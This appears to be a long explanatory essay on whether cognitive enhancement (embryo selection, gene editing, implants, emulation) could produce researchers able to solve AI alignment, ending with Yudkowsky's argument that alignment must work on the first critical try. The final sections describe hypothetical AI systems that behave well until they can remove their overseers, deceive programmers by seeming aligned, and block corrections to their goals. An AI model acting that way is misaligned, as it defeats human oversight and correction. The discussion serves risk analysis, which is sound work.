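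These findings count against the hope that smarter researchers would be harder to fool, because myside bias would be dangerous in a researcher with a favourite theory of alignment. They are not decisive, because the subjects were mostly university students and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for people several standard deviations more able than any of them. Muehlhauser wondered whether training could improve rationality and philosophical skill instead. The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to MIRI, planned to find out, but he said it would first have to grow a great deal.

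He also suggested that enhancement might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them would recognise the dangers of AI and respond sensibly. For the reasons above, he did not expect this to help much. In a separate discussion on the forum, someone said more bluntly that enhanced people might "just get better at being crazy", and suggested studying intelligence, reflectiveness and altruism separately. There was some evidence that people with higher IQs cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

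A reader of Muehlhauser's post thought people of normal intelligence could probably build Friendly AI, and that the question should instead be how often a team that believes it has succeeded is right, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often than one with IQs of 150. A team able to find the answer in a hundred years may wrongly conclude after twenty that it already has it. Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years is for finding the right answer, and doesn't cover how many wrong answers the team would accept before then. Avoiding such mistakes is a better reason for wanting smarter researchers than working faster, though it depends on intelligence reducing the kind of self-deception that Stanovich and West studied.

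Muehlhauser also considered restricting enhancement to Friendly AI researchers and their supporters, which would speed up their work without speeding up everyone else's, but he thought secrecy would be "awfully hard" to maintain. He suggested that some people devoted to building Friendly AI might accept an enhancement with a serious drawback, such as a 10 percent chance of cancer, while AI researchers in general might not. One commenter proposed that MIRI pay for its employees to have genetically selected children, whom they would raise to care about the problem. Neither suggestion looks dependable, because people take large risks for ambition as well as for altruism, and children often do not adopt their parents' causes.

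Muehlhauser's main consideration was that a powerful enhancement would spread widely and speed up the whole economy and all of science. Whether this is good depends on whether Friendly AI has a better chance when the economy grows quickly or slowly. Fast growth would be harmful if builders of unfriendly AI can use extra money, computers and staff more readily than theorists of Friendly AI, who may have to take each step before they can see the next. Muehlhauser leaned, "sadly", towards the view that slower growth was safer, which made him doubtful about speeding up enhancement, though he otherwise thought well of it. One reader had also thought slower growth was safer and voted accordingly in 2012, but after another year of thought admitted to having no idea.

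His remaining point, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, was more favourable. If people became smarter, AI development might depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. The designers would then be more likely to know what they were building. Muehlhauser agreed but did not think the effect would be large enough to change the outcome.

Another reader believed that AI was about a decade away and that a theory of Friendliness would therefore come too late. They suggested using an AI that nobody had proved safe to enhance a chosen group of people, with a penalty for any plan that made the AI smarter than the group. Someone replied that to make a person much more intelligent without changing their goals, the AI would need a technical definition of human goals. Producing that definition is a large part of the problem of Friendly AI.

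### Bostrom on the order of technologies

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed these questions in a chapter on strategy. Its guiding principle was that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, even if they cannot stop any technology from arriving eventually. Enhancement is hard to place under this principle because it could speed up both kinds. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, a survey published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, listed cognitive enhancement, education and faster technology among the areas "where the sign is unclear".

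Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time people spend exposed to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and depends mainly on how well people have prepared. If state risks are high, humanity should hurry through its present condition. If they are low, it can take decades to prepare, long enough for enhanced children to grow up.

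Bostrom judged state risks to be low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10²² observable stars but no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so some step in the development of such a civilisation must be very hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something probably destroys civilisations at about humanity's stage. A hostile superintelligence is an unlikely cause, because it would spread visibly through space. Amodei concluded that people should worry more about other dangers, which would make waiting more dangerous. The weak point is that the hard step may be behind us. Life may almost never begin, in which case the lack of visible civilisations is not evidence of danger ahead.

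The summary also covers Bostrom's discussion of whole brain emulation, the most extreme of the routes through human minds. Emulated people might inherit human values, and researchers could predict their performance better than that of an entirely new kind of AI. But human values are not always kind, and nobody would know how an emulation would behave after modification. The research might also produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without reproducing any particular person, an outcome Bostrom thought would probably be bad.

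Even if emulation went well, someone might later build a superintelligent AI, and the world would have to get through a second transition. Emulated people would have some advantages by then, because they would be fast and numerous, and an AI is probably easier to control when the gap between it and its controllers is smaller. If they were also more intelligent than people today, they would bring some of the benefits of enhanced researchers. Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but he could not say whether it would reduce the total danger of both. He found emulation more attractive on the assumption that unaided humans are unlikely to solve the control problem, his term for how to keep a superintelligence from doing harm. Dai had made that assumption, but Muehlhauser had rejected it.

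Biological enhancement raises a similar difficulty about timing, since smarter people would make faster progress on both AI and the control problem. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning made at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists enhancement both as a dangerous path to superintelligence and as a way to prepare for it. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up work on control more than it speeds up AI, because speeding up both equally would leave the order of events unchanged.

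Suppose that at the present pace AI is 40 years away and a solution to the control problem is 60 years away. If enhancement makes work on both go one and a half times as fast, AI arrives after about 27 years and the solution after 40, which is still too late. If it doubles the pace of work on control but makes AI development only a quarter faster, the solution arrives after 30 years and AI after 32. For the solution to arrive first in this example, enhancement must multiply the pace of work on control by more than 1.5 times the factor by which it multiplies the pace of work on AI.

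Bostrom expected such a difference because the control problem has to be solved before the first superintelligence exists, so it depends more on foresight and abstract reasoning, which greater intelligence should improve most. People can solve many other technical problems through trial and error and experience, with time and equipment making up for a lack of brilliance. This difference also partly answers Muehlhauser's worry about growth, since enhancement might make AI arrive sooner but still leave people better prepared for it.

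The size of the difference depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker AI systems. If experiments on those systems reveal most of what can go wrong with stronger ones, work on control is more like ordinary engineering, and enhancement has less of a special advantage there. If they reveal little, foresight matters more, but its mistakes are also harder to catch. One of Roko's critics had argued on LessWrong that real-world evidence corrects people whatever their intelligence, while a high IQ without such evidence may only make someone better at "stacking ideas on top of each other". Roko replied that Friendly AI might not allow such correction, because the first failure could kill everyone.

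## 2014 to 2026: How much smarter people could be made, and how soon

Anyone who hopes to make people far more intelligent has to explain why evolution has not already done so. This difficulty is called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. As Benson-Tilsen states the law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, if evolution could have made a change to human brains and didn't, the change does not, on balance, help people to reproduce. If intelligence does help them to reproduce, a change that increases it must either have some disadvantage or be one that evolution could not reach.

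The law counts most heavily against drugs. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called it implausible, on evolutionary and neurological grounds, that a drug could make a person with a healthy brain dramatically more intelligent. A brain depends on many factors staying in balance, especially while it forms in the womb.

It is easier to explain why natural selection has not already made the improvements that other methods offer. Harmful mutations keep arising, and natural selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries some. A laboratory that chose among genomes could remove more of them in a few years than natural selection would in many generations. Some disadvantages of intelligence have also stopped mattering. A brain that burned more energy might have starved a hunter-gatherer, but people in rich countries can eat more. Engineers can also equip a brain with wires and radios, which no animal can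 grow. Finally, people may accept trade-offs that natural selection would select against, such as having greater ability but fewer children.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the genetic method already on sale. In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and computes a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Doctors then implant the embryo with the highest score.

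The expected gain over a random embryo is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*.

Here *E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The term *s* is the standard deviation among siblings of the part of the trait that the score can predict. About half of the genetic variation in a population is within families, so if a score captures a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, *s* is 15 × √(*R*²/2) points.

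Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated the gains in their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They set *s* at 7.5 points, which follows from the formula if a perfect score captures half of all variation in IQ. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, describes their simulation of 10 million couples. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points.

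No such score exists. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a large study of siblings to calculate more realistic gains. Common variants explained 14 percent of the variation in intelligence scores in that study, which Gusev treats as the most any score of this kind could explain. The best score available to Gusev explained 4.9 percent. The table applies the formula to all three cases.

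| Embryos to choose from | *E*(*n*) | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's perfect score | Gain if a score explains 14% | Gain if a score explains 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because embryos become increasingly rare further above the average. Even with a perfect polygenic score, selecting the best of a thousand embryos would add only 1.6 SDs, far short of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven.

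Prediction is weaker within families because a genetic score partly reflects people's circumstances as well as the effects of their genes. People who are genetically alike tend to live in the same regions and to have similar incomes and upbringings, so a variant can be associated with high test scores without causing them. Siblings share most of those circumstances, so a company that compares embryos from the same parents needs to test its score on pairs of siblings, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out.

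*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern, sets a higher ceiling than Gusev's. It estimates that common variants could explain more than 33 percent of the variation in intelligence, and more than 44 percent with better intelligence tests. The lower figure would give about 9 points from ten embryos. It comes from studies of unrelated people, so it may include some effects of family background. But Gwern is right about the tests, because a quiz that takes a few minutes measures intelligence imprecisely, which makes genes look less influential than they are. At least one company's score has since come close to Gusev's ceiling in tests on siblings, but the company keeps its algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot check the result.

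Clinics would achieve smaller gains than any of these figures. Women undergoing IVF typically have about five embryos, not ten, and the best of them may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of patients, using the best score available in 2016. With ten embryos and no losses, that score would have given a gain of about 3 points, but the realistic estimates for the two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

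### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

Shulman had described a way around these limits in 2009, and it is the part of the 2014 paper that matters most for the proposal. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos from a batch, grow their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make a new batch of embryos, and repeat the process. Nobody would be born until the last round. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each round would take six months or less, so a laboratory could fit ten generations into about five years.

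Each round of this repeated selection starts from the best of the previous round and reshuffles the genes, which avoids the diminishing returns of choosing from a single larger batch. Bostrom estimated that, with a perfect genetic score, choosing one embryo in ten would gain somewhat under 65 IQ points after five rounds and somewhat under 130 after ten. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced the work, suggested that iterated selection might be the only enhancement besides brain emulation strong enough to change the odds of getting Friendly AI first, but did not say whether it would raise or lower them.

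The method would require many donors at the start to avoid inbreeding, so a child might be only distantly related to the couple who raised it. Gwern guessed that the first set of embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. But a laboratory would need to do the breeding only once, since the resulting cell lines could supply any number of embryos.

Researchers have also proposed selecting at an earlier stage. An egg or sperm carries 23 chromosomes, and in most eggs and sperm the good and bad variants largely cancel out. A laboratory could avoid this if it could choose each chromosome separately. If all 23 contributed equally and the laboratory took the better of two versions of each, the gain would be √23, or about 4.8, times as large as from taking the better of two complete sets. Benson-Tilsen favours a related idea called iterated meiotic selection. Laboratory cells would repeatedly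 go through meiosis, the division that shuffles chromosomes and halves their number, and researchers would keep the best cells each time without making an embryo. Nobody can yet make human cells do this and keep growing in a dish.

### From 10 standard deviations to 50 points

Benson-Tilsen estimates what such methods could achieve with an existing score that explains more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The score's correlation with IQ is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to one third. Raising a genome by 10 SDs on the score should then raise expected IQ by 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

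Only about one person in 10²³ would reach 10 SDs on the score by chance, but repeated selection could produce such a person. Choosing the best of ten sibling embryos adds about 1.1 SDs to the score, so nine or ten rounds would be enough if the variation between embryos did not shrink.

Fifty points is a very large gain for one person, but less than half of the 105 that Benson-Tilsen's target requires. The children of average donors would have an average IQ of about 150. Roughly one person in 2,300 already has an IQ that high, or about 3.5 million people worldwide, and the argument for enhancement depends on the assumption that such people are not able enough to build Friendly AI.

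A better score could close much of the gap. A score would have to explain 49 percent of the variation in IQ to turn 10 SDs of selection into a gain of 7 SDs. Gwern's range of 33 to 44 percent would give 5.7 to 6.6 SDs, while Gusev's ceiling of 14 percent would give only 3.7. A laboratory using the present score would need 21 SDs of selection to gain 7 SDs.

Exceptional donors could also help. Gwern estimated that a clone of the most able donor available would be 3 to 4 SDs above the mean, after allowing for the non-genetic part of the donor's ability. If a laboratory started with such genomes and added 3.3 SDs by selection, the total would be close to 7 SDs above the mean.

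The enhanced children would differ a good deal from one another, because the score leaves 88 percent of the variation unexplained. If their intelligence followed a bell curve centered 3.3 SDs above the mean, about one in 20,000 would be more than seven SDs above it. A million of these children would include about fifty at the target. That might be enough for a research institute, but fewer than a million children are born in Britain each year.

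### Whether the arithmetic would hold

All these figures depend on the effects of genes adding up. The best-known argument that they do is the physicist Stephen Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). Hsu later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo scores.

Hsu's first argument is that relatives resemble one another roughly in proportion to the genes they share, as they would if the effects of genes simply added up. The second is that interactions between rare variants explain little of the difference between people. If two variants have an unusual effect only in combination, and each has a frequency of 10 percent, few people have both. Genes may therefore interact in complicated ways inside every brain while the differences between brains remain close to a simple sum of separate genetic effects.

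If about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, one SD corresponds to roughly the square root of that number, or 100 favourable variants. In this simplified model, von Neumann, whom Hsu places at about 6 SDs above the mean, would have had about 600 more of them than the average person. He would still have lacked thousands. Someone with nearly all of them would be about 100 SDs above the mean, if the variants' effects kept adding up that far.

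Breeders have shown that it can hold over large changes in a trait. In an experiment that began in the 1890s, they selected one line of maize for high oil content and another for low. After more than a hundred generations, the two lines differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and the high line was still improving. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay nearly one a day.

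The maize experiment is good evidence that populations contain far more variation than any individual shows. It is weaker evidence for iterated selection in people, because the breeders grew every generation and measured its oil. If a variant stopped helping, or plants became too sickly to set seed, the next round of selection corrected for it. A laboratory breeding human embryos would not measure anyone's intelligence between rounds. It would keep using a score estimated from ordinary people, most within 2 SDs of the mean, to choose genomes unlike any of theirs.

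Hsu's argument about rare variants has a similar limit. It explains why the differences between people alive today add up, but a genome with hundreds fewer harmful variants than anyone has ever had may respond differently to the removal of the next one. There may also be physical constraints. For example, if some variants work by making the brain larger, the head must still fit through the birth canal. These limits don't make a gain of 3 SDs implausible, since some people are already that far above average, but there is nobody at 7 SDs to check the prediction against.

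Weak prediction within families would reduce the gain at every level of selection. If the score explained 4.9 percent of the variance within families, Gusev's figure, rather than 12 percent, 10 SDs of selection would raise IQ by 2.2 SDs, or 33 points. Scores also predict poorly for people without European ancestry, because most participants in the underlying studies had European ancestry.

Selecting for intelligence can also have side effects, because one variant can influence several traits. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, cites a 2022 report of a causal link between higher IQ and Parkinson's disease, and warns that widespread selection for intelligence might lead to more cases. Gwern thinks the general pattern is favourable, because variants associated with higher intelligence are mostly associated with less disease. Both could be right, since selection could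 reduce disease overall while making Parkinson's more common. A clinic could lower the risk by selecting for health and intelligence together, though it would gain less in each than by selecting for that one alone.

Gusev points to a stranger finding from an analysis of British data. Variants that appeared to raise a child's own intelligence tended to be linked to lower intelligence in the child when only the parents carried them. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Gusev doubts that genes work in opposite directions like this, and suspects some unknown distortion in the data. But the same distortion could affect the scores clinics use.

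Only experience with real children could settle most of these questions, and there is hardly any. According to Gwern, the first baby from this kind of selection was born in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and says most of the data come from modelling, not births.

### Editing genes before birth

Editing would not require many embryos, because a laboratory could change the variants in a single one. In notes from 2016, Gwern calculated that correcting the strongest variant then known would add about half an IQ point, as much as embryo selection would add under clinic conditions at the time. The gains from separate edits can add up, but at half a point each, a gain of 105 points would take more than 200 edits, and most variants have smaller effects than the strongest.

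Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A polygenic score can use a variant that doesn't affect the trait as a marker if people usually inherit it along with one that does. Changing the marker would do nothing, so an editor has to find the causal variant, which is often unknown. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere in the genome.

The geneticist Peter Visscher and three co-authors modelled large-scale embryo editing in a *Nature* paper of January 2025, *Heritable polygenic editing*. They calculated that changing relatively few genetic variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and other common illnesses. They expected the technique to become feasible within about three decades, but warned that a variant which protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied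 in the same journal that embryo editing against disease was unsafe and unproven, regardless of the modelled benefits.

The paper is about disease, and its results do not carry over easily to intelligence. For some illnesses, a few variants have large effects. One version of the gene *APOE*, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease several-fold. No common variant is known to have a comparable effect on intelligence.

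The only publicly known births from edited embryos resulted from the work of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who altered a single gene to try to make children resistant to HIV. He announced the births of twin girls in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the law in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for a trial.

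Investors have nevertheless become interested. Preventive, an American start-up, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it aims to prevent disease.

Benson-Tilsen proposes editing stem cells in a dish rather than embryos, over many rounds if necessary, and making a child only from a cell with the right genome. He thinks that producing such a cell is "probably not that hard" and that turning it into a healthy baby is the main bottleneck. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and in eggs and sperm these marks form a pattern that an embryo needs to develop normally. Biologists do not fully understand this pattern and cannot reliably reproduce it in a cell from a dish.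 Iterated embryo selection and iterated meiotic selection face the same obstacle, so solving it would make nearly all the strong genetic methods possible.

### What clinics and laboratories can do now

Parents can already buy the weakest method. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) names four American companies that sell polygenic embryo scores, and at least two of them, Nucleus and Herasight, offer scores for intelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that parents were paying up to $50,000 for services that included IQ screening, according to UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine. Another company, Heliospect, offered a gain of about 3 to 7 IQ points, according to *How to Make Superbabies*. That range is consistent with Gusev's calculation if the parents have many embryos and the score is good, but a gain of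 that size would not produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

Countries' laws differ sharply on selecting embryos by polygenic score. Ishii compared ten countries that carry out many IVF treatments. The United States has no specific regulation of embryo testing and allows such selection, while Britain has declared it unlawful. Seven others, including China, Japan, Germany and France, probably do not permit it, and Russia may permit it for disease. Martschenko and Trejo add that the European bans have loopholes. Some British couples have used one to rank their embryos by predicted IQ.

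Public attitudes would limit the number of enhanced children even where the law did not. In older surveys collected by EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observed that people were about as doubtful of IVF until 1978, when the first IVF child was born healthy. Opinion may already be shifting, since Ishii reports that about half of Americans in recent surveys accepted selection for intelligence.

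Progress towards stronger methods depends mostly on growing eggs and sperm from other cells. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight's staff have called this a priority because it would give parents many more embryos to choose from. Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi had bred healthy mice from such eggs by 2016, but the work is much less advanced in people. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the nuclei discard half of their chromosomes, which produced 82 eggs. About 9 percent of those the team fertilised survived for six days, and they had abnormal chromosomes.

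The Oregon method would be of little use for enhancement even if it worked perfectly, because it needs a donated egg for every egg it makes. Large-scale selection requires cells that multiply in the laboratory and then mature into eggs, as Hayashi's did. Forecasters on Metaculus expected the first human birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells by 2036, and later moved their median date to 2033. Even after such a birth, researchers would still be far from producing ten consecutive generations in a dish.

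### Changing adult brains

A method that worked on adults could start with the most able people alive, who could consent and would already be trained. Benson-Tilsen reviews several such methods and doubts that any will match genetic changes made before birth.

The nearest equivalent for adults is to edit the genes in their brain cells. The benefit would be smaller than in an embryo, because some genes that affect intelligence act early in development and many brain cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of 2 or 3 SDs, and 3 would be enough for someone with an IQ of 160 to reach the target. But nobody yet knows how to get editing tools safely into billions of brain cells, or how much a fully developed brain would respond to the edits.

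Electrodes could add connections. About half of the human brain consists of long fibres linking its regions, which suggests that communication within the brain is valuable and uses a lot of resources. Wires could carry signals faster than these fibres and in less space. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a large effect on problem-solving would require more than a million connections, and that present implants provide fewer than 10,000. The device that Neuralink first put into a patient in January 2024 had 1,024 electrodes. Present electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which would be disastrous at a thousand times the scale.

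Linking two people's brains might take only tens of thousands of connections, which the next few generations of implants could provide. Whether the link would help is much less clear. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's objection that every brain represents ideas in its own way, so there is no common format for sending thoughts. Two brains might learn to interpret each other's signals with practice, as a brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that the pair would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

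Surgeons might also add neurons. Benson-Tilsen imagines growing more than 100 million in the laboratory and transplanting them. This would be a small addition to the roughly 86 billion in an adult brain, but it might matter if the neurons went to the right place. In experiments, clusters of human neurons have connected to the brains of mice. Nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality, or whether more of them would make a person better at solving problems. A more speculative idea is to find the few signalling molecules that control how a brain area develops and use them to give an adult the learning abilities of a child.

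Whole brain emulation would do away with the biological brain, so that researchers could test changes on copies of a person. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. Emulation also requires more than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, but by 2014 they still did not know how strong its connections were, which a working emulation would need. Benson-Tilsen adds that researchers understand little about the processes in a neuron that take more than about five seconds, and that human thought depends on them. Like Bostrom, Benson-Tilsen fears that partial success would help AI developers. Emulation also carries the greatest danger of changing what a person values.

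### How long it would take

Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of this work, has guessed that researchers could have a strong genetic method technically ready in five to ten years if they had between $200 million and $1 billion. That depends on biologists learning to give cultured cells the chemical marks of an egg or sperm. Gwern thought that iterated embryo selection was more than ten years away and might take decades, because stem-cell research has no steady trend to extrapolate from.

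The children must then grow up. The table assumes that well-funded work starts in 2027, that the first births follow a year after the method is ready, and that a researcher finishes training at 25.

| Course of events | Method ready | First strongly enhanced births | These children are 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development takes five years | 2032 | 2033 | 2058 |
| Development takes ten years | 2037 | 2038 | 2063 |
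| Development takes ten years, and regulators then wait for a slightly enhanced generation to reach 20 | 2037 | 2059 | 2084 |

The last case may be the most realistic for a country with strict medical regulation. A reader who discussed the timetable with Benson-Tilsen expected this kind of delay and guessed that strong enhancement was about fifty years away. A government could skip the wait, but it would then make large, irreversible changes to children before anyone knew how smaller changes had turned out.

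Exceptional children might save some years by starting research in their teens, but the first of them might not achieve much until others joined them as colleagues. Even the fastest course in the table ends long after 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. Genetic enhancement could therefore supply alignment researchers only if governments held back AI for at least thirty years, or if AI progress proved far slower than forecasters expect.

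A method that worked on adults would cut a quarter of a century from this schedule. A treatment ready in 2037 could produce enhanced researchers before 2040, many with years of experience in alignment. That is a strong reason to fund such methods even if each has a poor chance of working. But there is no sensible way to estimate when one will be ready, because nobody has yet shown that an implant, an edit or a transplant can make a healthy adult even slightly better at solving difficult problems. Researchers on the genetic side already have a polygenic score that works to some degree, mice bred from laboratory-grown eggs, and a list of the missing steps.

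## 2022 to 2026: The claim that alignment must work on the first critical try

Governments would have little reason to hold back AI for thirty years while enhanced researchers grew up unless today's researchers were very likely to fail at alignment. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought they might succeed, but by 2022 he expected them to fail. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for thinking that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, will kill everyone if people build it with present methods.

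He sets a low standard for success. He would settle for an AI that carried out some great engineering task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people, even if nobody could prove it safe and it did not share every human value. He also thinks the problem is solvable. He believes that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

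Yudkowsky compares these missing ideas to a change in how neural networks pass signals from one layer to the next. In the field's first decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that works badly when there are many layers. Researchers later switched to max(*x*, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It works much better and anyone can learn it in a minute, but researchers took decades to find it. Yudkowsky expects people to still be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids when they make the first critical try.

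### Why practice on weaker systems might not be enough

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubts that it will be enough. Developers train an AI by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the network. They cannot train it this way on actions that would kill them, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones.

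A stronger AI also has options that a weaker one doesn't, such as getting rid of the people in charge of it. Bensinger and colleagues think testing an AI that lacks that option is like giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse real power. Behaving well until a chance comes is an obvious enough strategy that people of modest intelligence can manage it.

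Some problems may appear only when an AI is already dangerous. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that deceives its programmers by appearing more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky doesn't know how early this problem would appear compared with the other problems of superintelligence, so he guesses that its timing is about average. In that case, around half of the problems would first appear after AI systems have started to deceive people, when their behaviour is no longer good evidence of their goals.

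Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form in a weak AI system, and find solutions that still worked on a strong one. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds hard, though he does not call it impossible.

Developers also cannot stop at weak systems, because others would build stronger ones. He therefore sees a time limit as well as a single try. Either constraint alone, he writes, would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. A halt in AI development would remove the time limit, but people would still have only one try, which more able researchers are supposed to help with.

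Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares divides history into the period "before" AI can kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and the period "after", when AI must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second.

### The comparison with space probes

Yudkowsky (2026) states the argument more fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, comparing a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when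 the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but they could not reproduce eleven weightless months on Earth. The mission failed even though they knew the relevant physics exactly and had the experience of earlier probes.

Engineers can fix software faults on some space probes by radio, but not a fault that stops the probe from receiving their messages. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. A misaligned AI might block corrections on purpose, since almost any goal gives it a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

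These cases show that careful people with good tests and a sound theory can fail at something they get to try only once, but not how often this happens. Both Viking landers reached the surface of Mars and worked, although NASA had never landed anything there. Yudkowsky thinks that space engineers succeed more often than not because they attempt only projects that, according to well-established science, should work if nothing surprising happens. He compares building a superintelligence today to making a contagious virus that stops ageing, which the same engineers would refuse to attempt because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like.

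So most of the pessimism comes from his view that people understand AI very poorly, and having only one try makes that ignorance fatal. The comparison with a probe may understate the danger, because an AI might behave well in testing in order to be released, which a probe cannot do. But it may also overstate the danger, because a launch is a single event, whereas AI developers can release a long series of systems, each only slightly more capable than the last.

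### Judgement when there is only one try

The less people can learn before the critical try, the more depends on the designers' judgement. In the invented example, one candidate design in a hundred would work. If a team approves 10 percent of the designs that would fail, a design it approves has about an 8 percent chance of working. If a more careful team approves only 0.1 percent of them, the chance is about 90 percent.

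In ordinary engineering, where a team can see and survive its failures, the less careful team would eventually succeed too. Even if it learned nothing from its failures, it would need twelve approved designs on average to get one that works, and 27 would give it a nine-in-ten chance of at least one success. A team that gets only one try cannot make up for poor judgement this way.

Tests on weaker systems can also catch some unsound designs. If we assume, generously, that these tests expose every flaw that can show up in a weak system and never reject a sound design, the only unsound designs left are those whose flaws appear only at the dangerous level. The table, which also uses invented numbers, gives the chance that a design is sound if it has passed the tests and the team has approved it.

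| Share of unsound designs whose flaws appear only at the dangerous level | Team approves 10% of the unsound designs it sees | Team approves 1% | Team approves 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| Half | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

If half of the unsound designs have late flaws, even perfect tests raise the less careful team's chance only from 8 to 15 percent, and better judgement helps far more than better experiments. If only one in a hundred has a late flaw, people of ordinary judgement can reach 90 percent with the tests, and enhanced researchers would add little. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about which row of this table is closest to the truth.

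The table probably overstates how much judgement helps, because it is based on the assumption that designers spot late flaws as easily as early ones. A flaw that no experiment can reveal is probably also harder to think of. Enhanced researchers would be most useful if experiments gave them plenty of clues but no conclusive answer.

### "Back off and augment"

LessWrong reviews each year's posts about a year later. For the review of 2022, Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked with MIRI for many years, wrote *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Kosoy divided the field into "Prosers", who expect gradual progress and rely on experiments, and "Poets", typified by Yudkowsky, who expect sudden jumps and want to solve problems on paper first.

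Yudkowsky rejected the description in a comment. He did not think people could solve alignment by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping the good behaviour would last, but he did not think solutions worked out on paper would work either. His message to humanity was "back off and augment", which he contrasted with backing off to solve the problem with a clever theory.

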